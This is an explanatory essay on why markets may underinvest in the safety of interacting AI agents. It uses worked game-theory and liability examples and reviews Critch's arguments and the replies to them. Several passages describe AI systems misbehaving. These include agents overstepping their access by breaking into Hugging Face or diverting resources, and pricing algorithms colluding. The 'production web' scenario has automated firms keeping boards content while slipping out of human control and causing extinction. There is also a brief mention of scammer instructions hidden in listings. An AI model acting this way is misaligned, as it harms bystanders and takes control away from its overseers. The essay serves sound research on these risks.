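# Market incentives and coordination failures in the safety of interacting AI agents

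## Interacting agents, private costs and social costs

AI agents are software systems that plan and carry out multi-step tasks on someone's behalf, such as buying supplies, booking travel or writing code. Companies and individuals have begun to use their agents to deal with other people's agents, and some of these interactions cause harm even when each agent does what its owner intended. Preventing such harm depends partly on engineering and partly on financial incentives. A firm has a commercial reason to take a precaution when doing so saves or earns it more than the precaution costs. Economists have long studied cases where this incentive is too weak, either because someone else suffers the loss or because no firm gains by acting alone. Most work applying their ideas to AI agents is very recent.

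### A sale between two agents

Suppose a bakery owner tells an AI agent to find a second-hand dough mixer for under $2,000. A kitchen-equipment dealer has its own agent, which lists mixers, answers questions and haggles. The two agents meet on an online marketplace that a third company runs.

Each of them is an *agent*, and more than a chatbot, because it works in a loop. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework that the Gradient Institute prepared for the Australian government, describes the loop as planning, acting on the surroundings, observing the outcome and repeating. The *principal* is the person or organisation an agent acts for, here the bakery owner for one agent and the dealer for the other. The *developer* is the firm that trained the underlying model. The *deployer* is the firm or person that puts the agent to work and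 sets its task. A bakery owner who instructs the agent herself is both principal and deployer. If she signs up with a purchasing service that runs agents for hundreds of shops, the service becomes the deployer and she remains the principal. A setting like this, in which agents serving different principals interact, is a *multi-party deployment*.

These roles matter because each party controls different precautions. The developer can train the model to ignore instructions that a scammer has hidden in a product listing. The deployer can cap what the agent spends without approval. The marketplace can check who is behind each agent, or block agents altogether. Retailers differ widely in how much access they allow agents, and Amazon blocks outside agents, according to PYMNTS's *AI Agents Knock. Retailers Decide How Wide to Open the Door* (2026).

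In *Project Deal* (2026), Anthropic gave 69 of its employees an AI agent each and let the agents trade the employees' belongings for a week without human approval of individual deals. The agents closed 186 deals worth just over $4,000. In parallel runs, Anthropic gave some participants a weaker model. Agents using the stronger model sold the same item for $2.68 more on average and paid $2.45 less when buying. The median price was $12. Participants with weaker agents rated their deals as equally fair. The participants were volunteers from one company and had little at stake, so the experiment is better evidence that such markets can work than of how they behave when firms compete in them for profit.

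A bad price moves money from one side to the other, so it may be unfair, but it does not make society as a whole poorer. Suppose instead that the bakery's agent skips a recall notice and buys a mixer with faulty wiring, which starts a fire that injures an employee and damages the flat upstairs. Nobody gains from the fire. Any part of the employee's and neighbour's losses that the bakery does not pay for is an *external cost*, meaning a cost that someone's choice imposes on others and that the chooser does not pay.

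Writers on AI agents often use the idea of an external cost more loosely. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) traces the effects of a purchasing agent's order on the vendor, a rival's revenue, the manufacturer's cash and, where the product is safety-critical, the risk to workers. None of these parties took part in the decision to delegate. But a rival's lost sale is ordinary competition, which moves money from one firm to another, and a policy to prevent it would do harm. The risk to workers is an external cost in the strict sense. The paper also points out that an agent that misreads a page keeps placing bad orders until someone corrects the page or stops the agent, whereas a clerk would place only one.

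### Three settings and three kinds of failure

How much anyone can do about a harmful interaction depends on the rules the agents share. Reid and colleagues sort deployments by the minimum governance that binds any two interacting agents.

Under *singular governance*, one organisation deploys and governs every agent and can change any of them at will, as when an insurer runs a chain of agents that process claims. Project Deal is another example, since Anthropic ran all the agents, although they served 69 different people. Under *federated governance*, several organisations deploy agents under shared rules, which they either negotiate among themselves or accept from an intermediary. The bakery and the dealer, for example, share the marketplace's terms. *Open environments* have no common authority. An agent on the public web may be unable to establish whom its counterparty acts for, or whether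 the counterparty is an AI system.

An agent can end up in a setting its deployer didn't plan for. For example, a company may build a customer-service agent assuming that people will write to it. If a customer sends an agent instead, the company no longer controls every agent in the conversation.

Reid and colleagues consulted industry and found that, in mid-2026, organisations rarely connected agents to one another by design, and most public-facing agents had narrow tasks and strict limits. Walmart already used agents to negotiate with suppliers, but people still negotiated for the suppliers. Much of what researchers know about interacting agents therefore comes from experiments and economic models. The framework covers interaction risks and explicitly excludes market failures. It identifies gaps that no existing party is in a position to close, but does not examine which of the other gaps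 firms would pay to close.

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) examines what can go wrong between the agents themselves. It distinguishes three kinds of failure according to the agents' goals and whether their cooperation is desirable.

*Miscoordination* occurs when agents have the same goal but choose incompatible actions. Hammond and colleagues trained one language model on the American practice of pulling to the right for an emergency vehicle and another on an Indian convention of pulling to the left. The two models failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 trials when they shared a simulated road. Models without this training failed in 2 of 40.

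*Conflict* occurs when agents with different but overlapping goals reach an outcome even though another would have been better for at least one party and worse for none. An assistant that reserves a table at every restaurant in town, so that its user can choose later and cancel the rest, serves that user well, but if every assistant does this, nobody can get a table. This kind of conflict can arise even when no agent is defective. Hammond and colleagues stress that making each agent faithful to its own principal does not prevent conflict between principals whose interests diverge.

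*Collusion* is cooperation, typically in markets, that outsiders have reason to oppose. After German petrol stations adopted price-setting algorithms in 2017, margins rose by 28 percent in markets with two competitors. Those algorithms were much simpler than current agents.

This classification describes what happens between agents, but not who has a reason to prevent it. If two delivery vehicles keep scraping each other at a junction, both operators lose money and will probably fix the problem. If the same vehicles block an ambulance, the main victim is a patient who isn't a customer of either company.

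### What it means for a market to supply safety

Firms provide safety to the extent that it is profitable. A deployer spends on care until the next dollar spent reduces its own expected loss (the size of a loss multiplied by its probability) by just a dollar. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) models deployers in much the same way, with each weighing the revenue from its agents against the costs of computing and of checking their work, plus any liability it actually faces.

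An example with invented numbers shows how much depends on that last item. Suppose a deployer can spend *x* thousand dollars on care, such as testing, spending limits and human checks. The probability of a serious accident is 0.1/(1 + *x*), so it starts at 10 percent with no care and falls more slowly with each further thousand. An accident does $1 million of harm, and the deployer bears a share *s* of it. In thousands of dollars, the deployer's expected cost is

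*x* + *s* × 1,000 × 0.1/(1 + *x*) = *x* + 100*s*/(1 + *x*).

At the margin, another unit of care costs 1 and saves the deployer 100*s*/(1 + *x*)². The deployer stops where the two are equal, which gives

*x* = 10√*s* − 1.

If the share is one percent or less, it spends nothing. The total social cost includes all the harm, whoever suffers it, and equals *x* + 100/(1 + *x*).

| Share of harm the deployer bears | Spending on care | Accident probability | Deployer's expected cost | Expected cost to others | Total social cost |
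|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 1% | 19 | 0 | 19 |
| 0.25 | 4 | 2% | 9 | 15 | 24 |
| 0.04 | 1 | 5% | 3 | 48 | 51 |

*All amounts in thousands of dollars.*

When the deployer bears the whole harm, the spending that best serves its own interest also minimizes the total cost. Accidents still happen one time in a hundred, because preventing more of them would cost more than it saved. As the deployer's share of the harm, *s*, shrinks, it cuts its spending. Its own costs fall from 19 to 9 to 3, which looks like good management from inside the firm, but the total cost rises to 51. At the deployer's chosen level of care, one more dollar spent on care would save society 1/*s* dollars, which is $4 when the share is a quarter and $25 when it is 0.04.

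Cutting a firm's share of the harm from all of it to a quarter raises the total by only 5, while the further cut to 0.04 adds 27. If real precautions behave like this, making firms bear a substantial part of the harm achieves most of what full responsibility would. This result depends on the assumed curve, in which the first few thousand dollars spent on precautions prevent most of the preventable harm. If precautions reduce harm only after a large outlay, such as a complete redesign of how agents prove their identity, a firm that bears a quarter of the harm might take none.

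Economists say that a firm *internalises* a cost when it bears the cost itself. Court-ordered damages, refunds, lost customers and repairs to the firm's own systems all raise the share of a loss that it internalises. The share falls when something keeps the firm from paying in full, for example because the victim cannot tell which agent caused the loss or because the deployer is judgment-proof, meaning too poor to pay the full damages.

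Firms' decisions can leave out the harm they cause one another even when every firm knows of the danger. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026) presents a theoretical model in which companies' agents divert computing resources from useful work, and the diversion can also damage other companies. The paper's real-world example is the 2026 attack in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Investors in the model account for their exposure to such losses, but each takes the probability of a loss as given, even though their own investments help determine it.

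The example above also holds the number of agents fixed. A firm that bears only part of the harm its agents cause has reason to run too many of them as well as to monitor them too little. *The Security Cost of Intelligence* (2026) reaches this result for security breaches, which can spread from an agent with access to many systems to customers, business partners and critical infrastructure. In its model, a regulator who can limit deployment but cannot control the firm's defences has to set a tighter limit. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* identifies an opposing incentive, since a firm with more agents has more to lose and therefore more reason to check them. But that incentive depends on the losses the firm itself bears, so it is weakest where the firm's share of the harm is smallest.

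The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), the broadest expert assessment of AI risk, takes a similar view. A panel with nominees from more than 30 countries and international organisations advised on the report, which lists market failure among the main obstacles to managing the risks of general-purpose AI. It argues that firms have less incentive to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace, and that many potential harms fall on third parties. It adds that a developer that delays a release for more testing may lose customers to a less cautious rival, and that it remains unclear how well existing liability law fits AI. The report covers AI in general and does not estimate the size of the shortfall in safety spending. It also groups together several problems that have different solutions.

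### Four gaps and their remedies

Law and economics studies how legal rules affect incentives. In this field, intervention in a market is justified only where market mechanisms are likely to fail, a principle that *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (2026) states in a discussion of bargaining between agents. The choice of intervention depends on how those mechanisms fail, and there are four cases to distinguish.

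With an **external cost**, the party that could take care does not bear the harm. The remedy is to raise that party's share of the harm, through liability or a charge, or to require the care directly. In the worked example, raising the deployer's share from 0.25 to 1 increases its spending from 4 to 9. A rule requiring spending of 9 would have the same effect, but the regulator would have to know that 9 is the right amount, whereas liability gives the deployer a reason to find that out itself.

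A **public good** is something that everyone can use without using it up and that cannot be withheld from those who did not pay. Suppose published research on how agents from rival companies behave together would cost $3 million and save each of ten deployers $1 million in accidents. The research is worth $10 million in total, but no deployer will spend $3 million to save $1 million, and each would prefer that another paid. Liability does not solve this, because the research would go unfunded even if the $1 million already included all the harm each deployer causes. Funding it requires a way to pool the money, through a joint fund or taxes.

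In a **collective-action problem**, everyone would be better off if everyone acted, but each party does better by not acting. For example, two companies might offer restaurant-booking agents, and each can either limit its agents to one reservation per user per evening or set no limit. Unlimited reservations attract users, but if both companies allow them, restaurants start to demand deposits and both services suffer. The table gives monthly profits in thousands of dollars, with company A's listed first.

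| | B limits reservations | B reserves freely |
|---|---|---|
| **A limits reservations** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A reserves freely** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Whatever B does, A earns 1 more by reserving freely, and the same holds for B. Both therefore reserve freely and earn 1 each, when they could have earned 3 each by setting limits. A joint promise to set limits doesn't change this by itself, because each company still gains by breaking it. A penalty of more than 1 for reserving freely does change the outcome, provided that someone can detect violations and collect the penalty. The problem overlaps with that of a missing public good, since contributing to a common fund is also a collective-action problem. They differ in that a government or a wealthy donor can buy a piece of research for everyone, whereas only the companies themselves can limit their reservations.

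A **coordination game** has several stable outcomes, and each party wants to do what the others do. Suppose the booking companies and the restaurants' software suppliers must choose between two message formats, in which "confirmed" means slightly different things. Format 1 is better designed, but a mismatch causes lost bookings and is worst for everyone.

| | B uses format 1 | B uses format 2 |
|---|---|---|
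| **A uses format 1** | 3, 3 | 0, 0 |
| **A uses format 2** | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

This case requires no penalty. Once both companies expect format 1, neither gains by leaving it, just as no driver gains by switching to the other side of the road. A published standard or an announcement by a large marketplace may be enough to create that expectation. But if both already use format 2, a company's payoff drops from 2 to 0 if it switches alone, so an inferior or less safe convention can survive for years even though everyone would prefer the other one. The remedy is then a common date for the switch, and perhaps help with its cost.

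Choosing the wrong remedy wastes effort. A voluntary code of conduct can settle which format firms use but will do little about free reserving, while fines for using the wrong format would punish firms for a mismatch they already want to avoid. Real problems often combine several gaps. For agents to identify themselves reliably on the open web, someone has to build a registry that everyone can consult, which is a public good. Marketplaces then have to settle on the same registry, which is a coordination game. Each marketplace also has to turn away unidentified agents whose business it wants, so even a fully funded and universally recognised registry could fail if marketplaces keep accepting those agents.

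## Will firms pay for one-user alignment but not for multi-party safety?

Andrew Critch, a computer scientist then at the University of California, Berkeley, argued in 2020 and 2021 that companies would work hard on *one-user alignment*, which means getting an AI system to do what one person or organisation wants, because customers pay for that. He expected them to do much less about *multi-party safety*, which concerns harm that arises among many people and many AI systems. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (Critch and Krueger, 2020) calls the corresponding settings "single/single" and "multi/multi", where the first word refers to the number of people and the second to the number of AI systems. A company counts as one person in this scheme if it is coherent enough for an AI system to treat it as one.

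Critch's main worry is human extinction, but most of his argument applies to smaller harms too. It has five steps:

1. Companies profit from AI that does what its user wants, so they will do most of the work on one-user alignment without outside help.
2. They profit much less from preventing harm that is spread over many parties, so they will neglect it.
3. One-user alignment does not by itself produce multi-party safety.
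4. People cannot simply leave it to AI systems to supply multi-party safety later.
5. Researchers outside the companies should therefore put more of their effort into multi-party safety.

The two claims about profit are empirical and can be checked against what companies sell and spend money on. The claim that one-user alignment is not enough is partly mathematical. A proof can show that failures are possible despite such alignment, but finding out how common or severe they are requires evidence. The claim about leaving the problem to AI is a forecast about the technology and the institutions that will use it. The conclusion is advice, and it also assumes that outside researchers can make progress on the neglected problems.

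### What customers pay for

The argument for the first claim about profit is that the research is difficult, but a company that succeeds can sell the result. In the podcast interview *Andrew Critch on AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety* (Future of Life Institute, 2020), Critch describes Netflix's contest for better film recommendations as an alignment problem, since a good entry had to predict what viewers would like. He also thinks there is no chance that Uber, Google or Amazon would release products without considering whether they keep working when conditions change.

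Critch uses two examples to explain why multi-party safety pays less. One is the pollution from a commuter's car, a typical external cost. In the other, a patient sees a specialist and then receives a large bill because nobody had obtained the insurer's approval. The doctor, the office staff and the insurer each handled part of the process. None of them wanted this result, and no one in particular was at fault. Critch expects the most dangerous failures of AI to look like the billing example.

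The two examples differ because the commuter gains from driving, whereas nobody at the clinic gains from the missing approval, and a better booking system might pay for itself. Critch describes the neglected problems as both hard and unprofitable, but some multi-party problems are only hard, and a company could make money by solving them. His claim is most convincing where the people harmed are not customers of anyone who could prevent the harm. The law may not help them much either. Critch (2020), in *Some AI Research Areas and Their Relevance to Existential Safety*, points out that in most legal systems, harm is easier to define and punish when one party is responsible. A company can therefore make its product safe enough to sell legally and still contribute to harm that several products cause together.

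In the same post, Critch scores ten research areas by how neglected they were in 2015 and 2020 and how neglected he expected them to be in 2030. He calls the scores entirely subjective. The table lists eight of the ten areas, and a score of 10 means most neglected.

| Research area | Aim | 2015 | 2020 | 2030 (forecast) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference learning | Work out what people want | 5 | 1 | 0 |
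| Multi-agent reinforcement learning | Train several agents by trial and error in a shared environment | 5 | 4 | 0 |
| Robustness | Keep systems reliable when conditions change | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Interpretability | Make a system's reasoning understandable | 8 | 6 | 2 |
| Side-effect minimisation | Stop systems from doing unintended damage | 6 | 5 | 4 |
| Computational social choice | Turn many people's preferences into group decisions | 7 | 5 | 4 |
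| Accountability | Hold people and institutions responsible for what their systems do | 8 | 7 | 5 |
| Agent foundations | Develop the basic theory of agents and decisions | 9 | 8 | 7 |

Critch gave multi-agent reinforcement learning a zero, even though he worries about interacting agents, because he expected companies to want fleets of machines that work together and to pay for the research that makes this possible. A warehouse operator loses money whenever its robots block one another, but much less when its delivery vans block the street outside. Critch expected companies to neglect the interests of people outside the fleet. Accountability research mainly serves these people, including regulators, neighbours and victims.

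Critch expected every area, including accountability, to become less neglected by 2030, so he was predicting a relative shortage. He thought interpretability would become profitable once engineers had to understand their products better to improve them. His highest forecast of neglect, for agent foundations, does not fit the pattern, because this research can involve just one agent. A more likely explanation is that basic theory is a public good. Critch estimated that about half of the world's progress in the area came from one small research institute.

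### The production web

Critch (2021), in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like*, illustrates the danger with a story he calls the production web. Technology companies sell software that can run much of a business. Managers use it to automate their own jobs, and companies that hold back fall behind. Automated companies in materials, construction, property and utilities increasingly trade with one another because they negotiate faster than companies run by people. Eventually they need nothing from anyone else. They still supply people with plenty of cheap goods, so courts that look for harm to consumers find little to object to. Board members can no longer tell whether the companies are serving humanity or merely keeping it content. By the time people agree that something has gone wrong, they depend on the companies too much to shut them down. The companies then use up or destroy farmland, drinking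 water and oxygen, which people need and machines do not.

Critch tells the story several times with different details. In the original, companies abandon banks for digital currencies. In another version, engineers automate their jobs before managers do. In a third, banks automate themselves to keep up, and some countries loosen their rules to attract automated companies, so stricter countries have to follow or lose influence. The ending stays the same because competition rewards whoever automates next. Critch calls this a *robust agent-agnostic process*, meaning one that tends to continue after a disturbance and does not depend on who carries out which step. Fixing or shutting down one company's AI would not stop it. He therefore recommends reducing the competitive pressure as well as giving each system a strong preference against harming humanity.

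In the discussion that followed, Critch described how one company might take part. An automated chief executive at first meets the board regularly to check that its decisions match what the directors want. These meetings make the company slow and uncompetitive, so the board tells the system to carry on without them, even though it may warn that its decisions will then match the directors' wishes less well. Every board wishes the others would stop doing this, but a company that stopped alone would become uncompetitive. The boards have the same collective-action problem as the restaurant-booking companies, and antitrust law may make it harder for them to reach an agreement.

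Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, replied that these stories describe failures of one-user alignment. He considers it a standard example of misalignment when a system keeps its directors satisfied day to day while moving further from what they really want. An aligned chief executive would tell the board where things were heading, and would return the company's resources when the shareholders asked for them. This objection is awkward for Critch because he predicts that companies will largely solve one-user alignment, and if they do, it is unclear why the shareholders in the story lose everything.

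Critch answered that alignment is a matter of degree, and that it is dangerous to treat a number very close to 1 as if it were 1. If a system makes each decision safely with a probability of 99.99 percent, the chance that it makes a million independent decisions without an error is below 1 in 10⁴². In his post on research areas, Critch calculated that even a 55 percent chance of a million safe operations requires a probability of about 99.99994 percent for each. This arithmetic shows why small flaws matter, but it doesn't favour research on multi-party safety in particular, because the most direct way to reduce the error rate of each decision is to improve one-user alignment.

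The amount of work the check-ins require matters more to the dispute. If a few people could correct the automated chief executive in a day or two, and the board skips even that for fear of its rivals, then competition is the main cause of the failure, and an agreement among boards would prevent it. But if correcting the system takes a large share of the effort that went into building it, the developer never solved the technical problem. Better alignment methods would then reduce the work for every company at once, and might remove the temptation to skip the check-ins.

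### Perfect alignment and a bad outcome

*Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (Sourbut, Hammond and Wood, 2024) uses a mathematical model, independent of Critch's stories, to examine the claim that one-user alignment is not enough. In the model, each principal hands all decisions to one agent, and the agents' choices together determine what every principal gets. The model distinguishes four factors: how closely each agent's preferences match its principal's, how well the agent pursues them, how similar the agents' preferences are to one another, and how well the agents cooperate.

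In one of their examples, two self-driving cars each choose between an autobahn, worth 6, and a beachfront road, worth 2. If both choose the same road, congestion reduces the value for each by 3 on the autobahn and by 2 on the beachfront. Suppose each car's objective exactly matches its passenger's preferences. The table gives the value to each passenger, with car 1's passenger first.

| | Car 2 takes the autobahn | Car 2 takes the beachfront |
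|---|---|---|
| **Car 1 takes the autobahn** | 3, 3 | 6, 2 |
| **Car 1 takes the beachfront** | 2, 6 | 0, 0 |

Whatever the other car does, a car's own passenger does better on the autobahn, getting 3 instead of 2 if the other car also takes it and 6 instead of 0 if the other car takes the beachfront road. Both cars therefore take the autobahn and each passenger gets 3, even though both cars correctly understand and follow their instructions. If the cars took turns on the beachfront road, each passenger would average 4.

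The loss here is modest, but Sourbut and colleagues prove that it can approach the whole range of possible payoffs. In an invented example, each principal gets 99 if both agents cooperate and 1 if both try to exploit each other. If only one agent exploits the other, its principal gets 100 and the other principal gets nothing. Whatever the other agent does, exploiting gets an agent's own principal 1 more, so two perfectly loyal and competent agents both exploit, and each principal gets 1 instead of 99. The loss approaches the full range of payoffs as the 99 moves towards 100 and the 1 towards zero.

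Giving the agents similar goals may not help either. Sourbut and colleagues prove that even when agents have almost identical preferences, the only stable outcome can be close to the worst one. For example, suppose a client lets two contractors' agents each name a fee in whole dollars, from $2 to $1,000. The client pays both contractors the lower of the two fees, then moves $2 from the one who asked for more to the one who asked for less. Both agents want high fees. But if both ask for $1,000, either can get $1,001 by asking for $999. At every lower matching fee above $2, either can still gain by asking for $1 less. The only stable outcome, where neither agent gains by changing its fee alone, is $2 each.

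These proofs show that one-user alignment does not guarantee good results even for the users, but they do not show how many real interactions have payoffs like these. Sourbut and colleagues also generated games at random and found that the principals did better as each of the four measures improved. Alignment mattered more than capability in games with about ten outcomes, and they attribute this to the ease of coordinating in small games.

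Perfectly aligned agents that cooperate perfectly will reach an outcome in which no principal could gain without another losing, but that outcome may still heavily favour one principal. The model also assumes that everyone whose interests count has an agent, so it leaves out harm to bystanders. For example, if two sellers' agents learn to cooperate on prices, the sellers benefit and buyers pay more.

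### The price of keeping people in charge

Christiano also argued that companies that serve human purposes would fall behind their competitors only very slowly. In his example, one owner reinvests 95 percent of their income and spends the rest on human needs, while everyone else reinvests 99 percent. He estimated that this owner's share of the world economy would fall by about half by the time the economy had grown 10,000-fold.

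If wealth grows at a rate proportional to the share of income reinvested, the fall is smaller. The owner's wealth then grows 95/99 as fast as everyone else's, so it multiplies by

10,000^(95/99) ≈ 6,900

while the economy as a whole multiplies by 10,000. The owner's share falls to about 69 percent of its original level, which strengthens Christiano's case. The owner is also 6,900 times as rich as before.

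Critch agreed that supporting people would cost little in the long run. He was more concerned about an early period in which companies focused only on expansion quickly overtake the rest. For example, the automated chief executive's meetings with the board slow the company down, which could be a much larger loss than four percentage points of savings. Under the same formula, the outcome depends heavily on the size of the handicap.

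| Growth rate compared with everyone else's | Wealth multiplies by | Share of the economy compared with the start |
|---|---|---|
| 96% (Christiano's example) | 6,900 | 69% |
| 90% | 4,000 | 40% |
| 75% | 1,000 | 10% |
| 50% | 100 | 1% |

*Each row assumes that the economy as a whole grows 10,000-fold.*

Christiano's conclusion holds comfortably if keeping people in charge slows a company's growth by a few percent, but not if it halves the growth rate. Neither Christiano nor Critch offered a measurement of this slowdown. The formula also leaves out the possibility that a slower company will lose its customers to faster rivals and have to close.

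The argument also assumes that property is secure. Christiano thought that war could transfer wealth much faster than differences in savings do, and he wanted more discussion of the treaties that might prevent it. Taxes counteract the effect of saving, since they usually move money from people who save a lot to people who save little.

### Would governments step in?

Carl Shulman, who studies the long-term effects of AI, doubted that companies' incentives would decide the outcome, because a few governments hold most of the power. By his figures, the combined economy of the United States, its NATO allies and Japan was over $40 trillion in 2021, and China's was over $14 trillion, out of more than $130 trillion worldwide. These governments regulate companies, and sometimes invade small countries, for much weaker reasons than the threat of extinction. If their AI advisers were aligned well enough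 to be honest, they would warn leaders that uncontrolled competition was going to kill everyone, including them. Because these governments are few and rich, they could reach an agreement and pay for it. Shulman acknowledged that this could change if small firms or countries obtained equally powerful AI before the leading powers could block them.

Shulman's reply relies on governments to provide the safety that companies do not, so it is compatible with the claim that companies will neglect multi-party safety. It is strongest for catastrophes that threaten government leaders themselves. Even with excellent advice, leaders have no comparable reason to act when unwanted reservations clog a booking system.

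Critch was less confident about the great powers. In 2021 he personally estimated at least a 10 percent chance that two or more cultures would each gradually give up control of their technology until humanity died out, and at most about a 3 percent chance that a single power would take over the world.

Critch and Krueger acknowledge that historical examples support both sides. Scientists discovered in 1973 that certain industrial chemicals damage the ozone layer, and by 1987 countries had signed the Montreal Protocol to ban their production. They also cite the "flash crash" of May 2010, when competing firms' trading algorithms caused a sudden collapse in the US stock market. Fourteen years was fast for an international treaty, but it would be far too slow to contain a failure that spreads as quickly as trading software operates.

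Honest advisers can also be wrong. In Critch's 2021 post, two countries set up automatic retaliation against each other, and a malfunction starts a war that kills everyone. Another participant in the discussion proposed a version in which every AI system is loyal. Two governments hand over military decisions to systems they wrongly believe are excellent at making them. The systems sincerely recommend threats that will take effect automatically and describe them openly to the leaders, but they misjudge the danger, and the war moves too fast for the leaders to intervene.

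One objection was that leaders would not irreversibly hand such decisions to such poor forecasters, and that a capable system should estimate the risk accurately. The participant answered that leaders might trust a system's bargaining because it had done well at other tasks. They might discover its weakness at bargaining only if researchers had already developed ways to test how AI systems handle conflict. If so, Shulman's solution depends partly on the kind of research Critch wants more people to do.

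### Could aligned AI design the cooperation?

Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on AI alignment, questioned whether people need to solve the cooperation problem themselves. She suggested that once AI systems reliably serve their users, the users can ask those systems to design cooperative successors. An uncooperative system has an incentive to make itself cooperative if it sees a small chance that others will do the same. Kosoy considered this plausible but said it needed more research.

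The restaurant-booking companies can show when such an incentive exists. Each earned $3,000 a month if both limited reservations and $1,000 if both reserved freely. Suppose one company switches from an agent that always reserves freely to one that can inspect the other agent's program and limits its own reservations only after verifying that the other will too. Against a rival that always reserves freely, the new agent would also reserve freely, and the company would still earn $1,000. Against another agent of the new kind, the company would earn $3,000. If the chance of meeting one is *p*, the switch gains $2,000 × *p* a month on average. At a 5 percent chance, the gain is $100 a month, and the switch pays if inspection costs less than that. Critch and Krueger cite a proof by Critch that programs able to read one another's code can cooperate in this way.

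The result depends on agents being able to inspect each other's code. Companies have reasons to keep their code secret, and an agent on the open web may not know whom it is dealing with. Agents that can make reliable deals can also make them at other people's expense. Critch himself warned that research on cooperation between agents might help machines collude and gradually exclude people from decisions.

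Once the rules are designed, companies that profit from breaking them must still be willing to follow them. Kosoy's suggestion works best where knowledge or a common standard is missing, but it does little about external costs. An agent perfectly aligned with its principal will not spend the principal's money to protect strangers unless the principal wants it to, or a court or regulator makes it worthwhile.

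Critch had other reasons for not waiting. In his 2020 post he called it "a terrible idea" to leave questions of social choice to future AI systems, because people would be less able to judge whether the answers were reasonable. In the interview with the Future of Life Institute, he considered a plan to build a superintelligent system, align it with its creator and ask it how to organise society. He accepted that the plan was valid in principle but expected it to set institutions against one another, since each would want the system to follow its own values.

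Critch and Krueger expect any powerful one-user system to create a multi-party problem soon after it appears, because its developer will want to sell copies, rivals will want to reproduce it, outsiders will demand a say in its use, and its creators may disagree about what to do with it. Progress on one-user alignment can lead to harm if it makes the system attractive to buyers before anyone understands how the copies will interact.

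### Where outside researchers should work

Critch wanted to steer newcomers towards multi-party problems, especially people who would otherwise work on making AI more capable. He did not ask existing alignment researchers to change fields. His case for starting early is partly political. A company can more easily dismiss a government's demand as impossible if the necessary technique is ten years away than if it is one year away, so researchers weaken that excuse by publishing a workable method in advance.

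This reasoning affects which research Critch recommends. He rated research areas out of 10 for how much they would help prevent extinction, giving accountability 8, computational social choice 7 and preference learning 1. He gave multi-agent reinforcement learning 2, although it is the area most directly about interacting agents. Critch expected companies to use it mainly to deploy fast-moving fleets of machines that might endanger everyone else.

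Christiano still expected more from work on one-user alignment and was sceptical of most of the coordination research that Critch proposed. Comparing how neglected the two problems are does not settle this disagreement. Researchers may avoid a problem because nobody knows how to make progress on it, and one more person in a crowded field may still find a method that every developer adopts.

Shulman thought that aligned systems could later do much of the technical research on cooperation, and that the more important coordination problems would arise earlier, among the people developing AI. But he agreed with Critch about the effect of competition, which he considered the main reason anyone would give inadequately aligned systems enough freedom to cause a catastrophe. If he is right, companies may not finish even the work on one-user alignment that Critch expected them to pay for. A company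 can profit from a system that its customers wrongly believe is aligned, and they may not discover the mistake until they rely on it.

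## Safety that customers pay for, and safety they cannot observe

A travel agency that puts a faulty chatbot on its website pays for some of the chatbot's mistakes itself. If the chatbot gives wrong legal advice about cancelling a booking, the agency may have to refund the customer, and may lose that customer and others who hear the story. The agency therefore has reason to pay more for a language model that makes fewer such mistakes, and a developer has reason to build one. This is the strongest argument for leaving safety to the market, because the incentive exists even if no one cares about strangers and no court would hold the developer responsible.

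### Who pays for a safer model

Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, works through this argument mathematically, with travel agencies as the example. One developer sells access to an AI model to *m* competing deployers. Only the deployers lose money when something goes wrong, so the developer cares about safety just because it affects what they will pay. Events happen in four steps:

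1. The developer decides how much data to use for safety training.
2. Each deployer bargains with the developer over its access fee.
3. Each deployer decides how much safety training to add with its own data.
4. The deployers decide how much to sell, and prices settle where customers buy all of it.

All the parties look ahead, so Tsoy solves the steps in reverse order. A deployer's cost per unit sold, including the cost of accidents, is

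*a* + *b*/(*k* + *n*^ρ)^β.

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| *n* | The developer's safety data, counted so that an AI model without extra safety training has *n* = 1 |
| *k* | The safety data that the deployer adds |
| ρ | How well the developer's data carry over to the deployer's task, between 0 and 1 |
| *a* | The deployer's unit cost with a perfectly trained AI model |
| *b* | The extra unit cost from accidents when *k* + *n*^ρ equals 1 |
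| β | How fast accidents fall as safety data grow |
| λ | What one data point costs the deployer |
| *A* | How much profit the deployer loses when its unit cost rises by 1 |

Call *k* + *n*^ρ the safety level. One more data point costs the deployer λ and saves it βb*A* divided by the safety level to the power 1 + β. The deployer stops adding data when the two are equal, which gives its investment, k\*:

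k\* = max(0, k_m − *n*^ρ), where k_m = (βb*A*/λ)^(1/(1+β)).

Here k_m is the safety level the deployer wants. The deployer buys whatever part of that level the developer has not already supplied.

For example, let β be 1 and ρ be 0.5. Suppose a data point costs the deployer $10, and accidents at a safety level of 1 would cost it $100,000 in profit. Then k_m is the square root of 10,000, or 100. If the developer has trained on 3,600 data points, these count as 60 for the deployer, which adds 40 of its own for $400. At the resulting safety level of 100, accidents still cost it $1,000. If the developer had trained on 10,000 data points, the deployer would add none.

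The deployer that spent 10√*s* − 1 thousand dollars on care, where *s* was its share of the harm, follows the same rule with β = 1. Tsoy's version includes that share in *b*, which covers only the losses that reach the deployer, such as a damaged reputation or a regulator's fine. If three quarters of the harm falls on other people, *b* is a quarter of what it would be if the deployer bore all the harm, and the deployer wants a safety level of 50 instead of 100.

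### Competition can raise spending on safety

Competition gives a deployer an extra reason to prevent accidents, because lower accident costs let it charge less and take customers from its rivals. Much of the deployer's gain is its rivals' loss, so the industry as a whole benefits less than the deployer does. Tsoy finds that deployers generally spend more on their own safety training than would maximise the industry's total profit, unless the developer has already supplied all the safety they want, in which case they spend nothing.

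They can even spend more than is best for the market, which Tsoy measures by adding customers' benefits from what they buy to the profits of all the firms. The result depends on the number of deployers and on γ, a number between 0 and 1 that measures how similar their products are. Deployers overspend when

γ²(*m* − 1) + γ > 2.

This takes at least eight deployers when γ = 0.5, but only three when γ = 0.9, where customers hardly care which deployer they use. The table uses Tsoy's formulas with β = 1 to compare the safety level deployers choose with the best level for a market of the same size.

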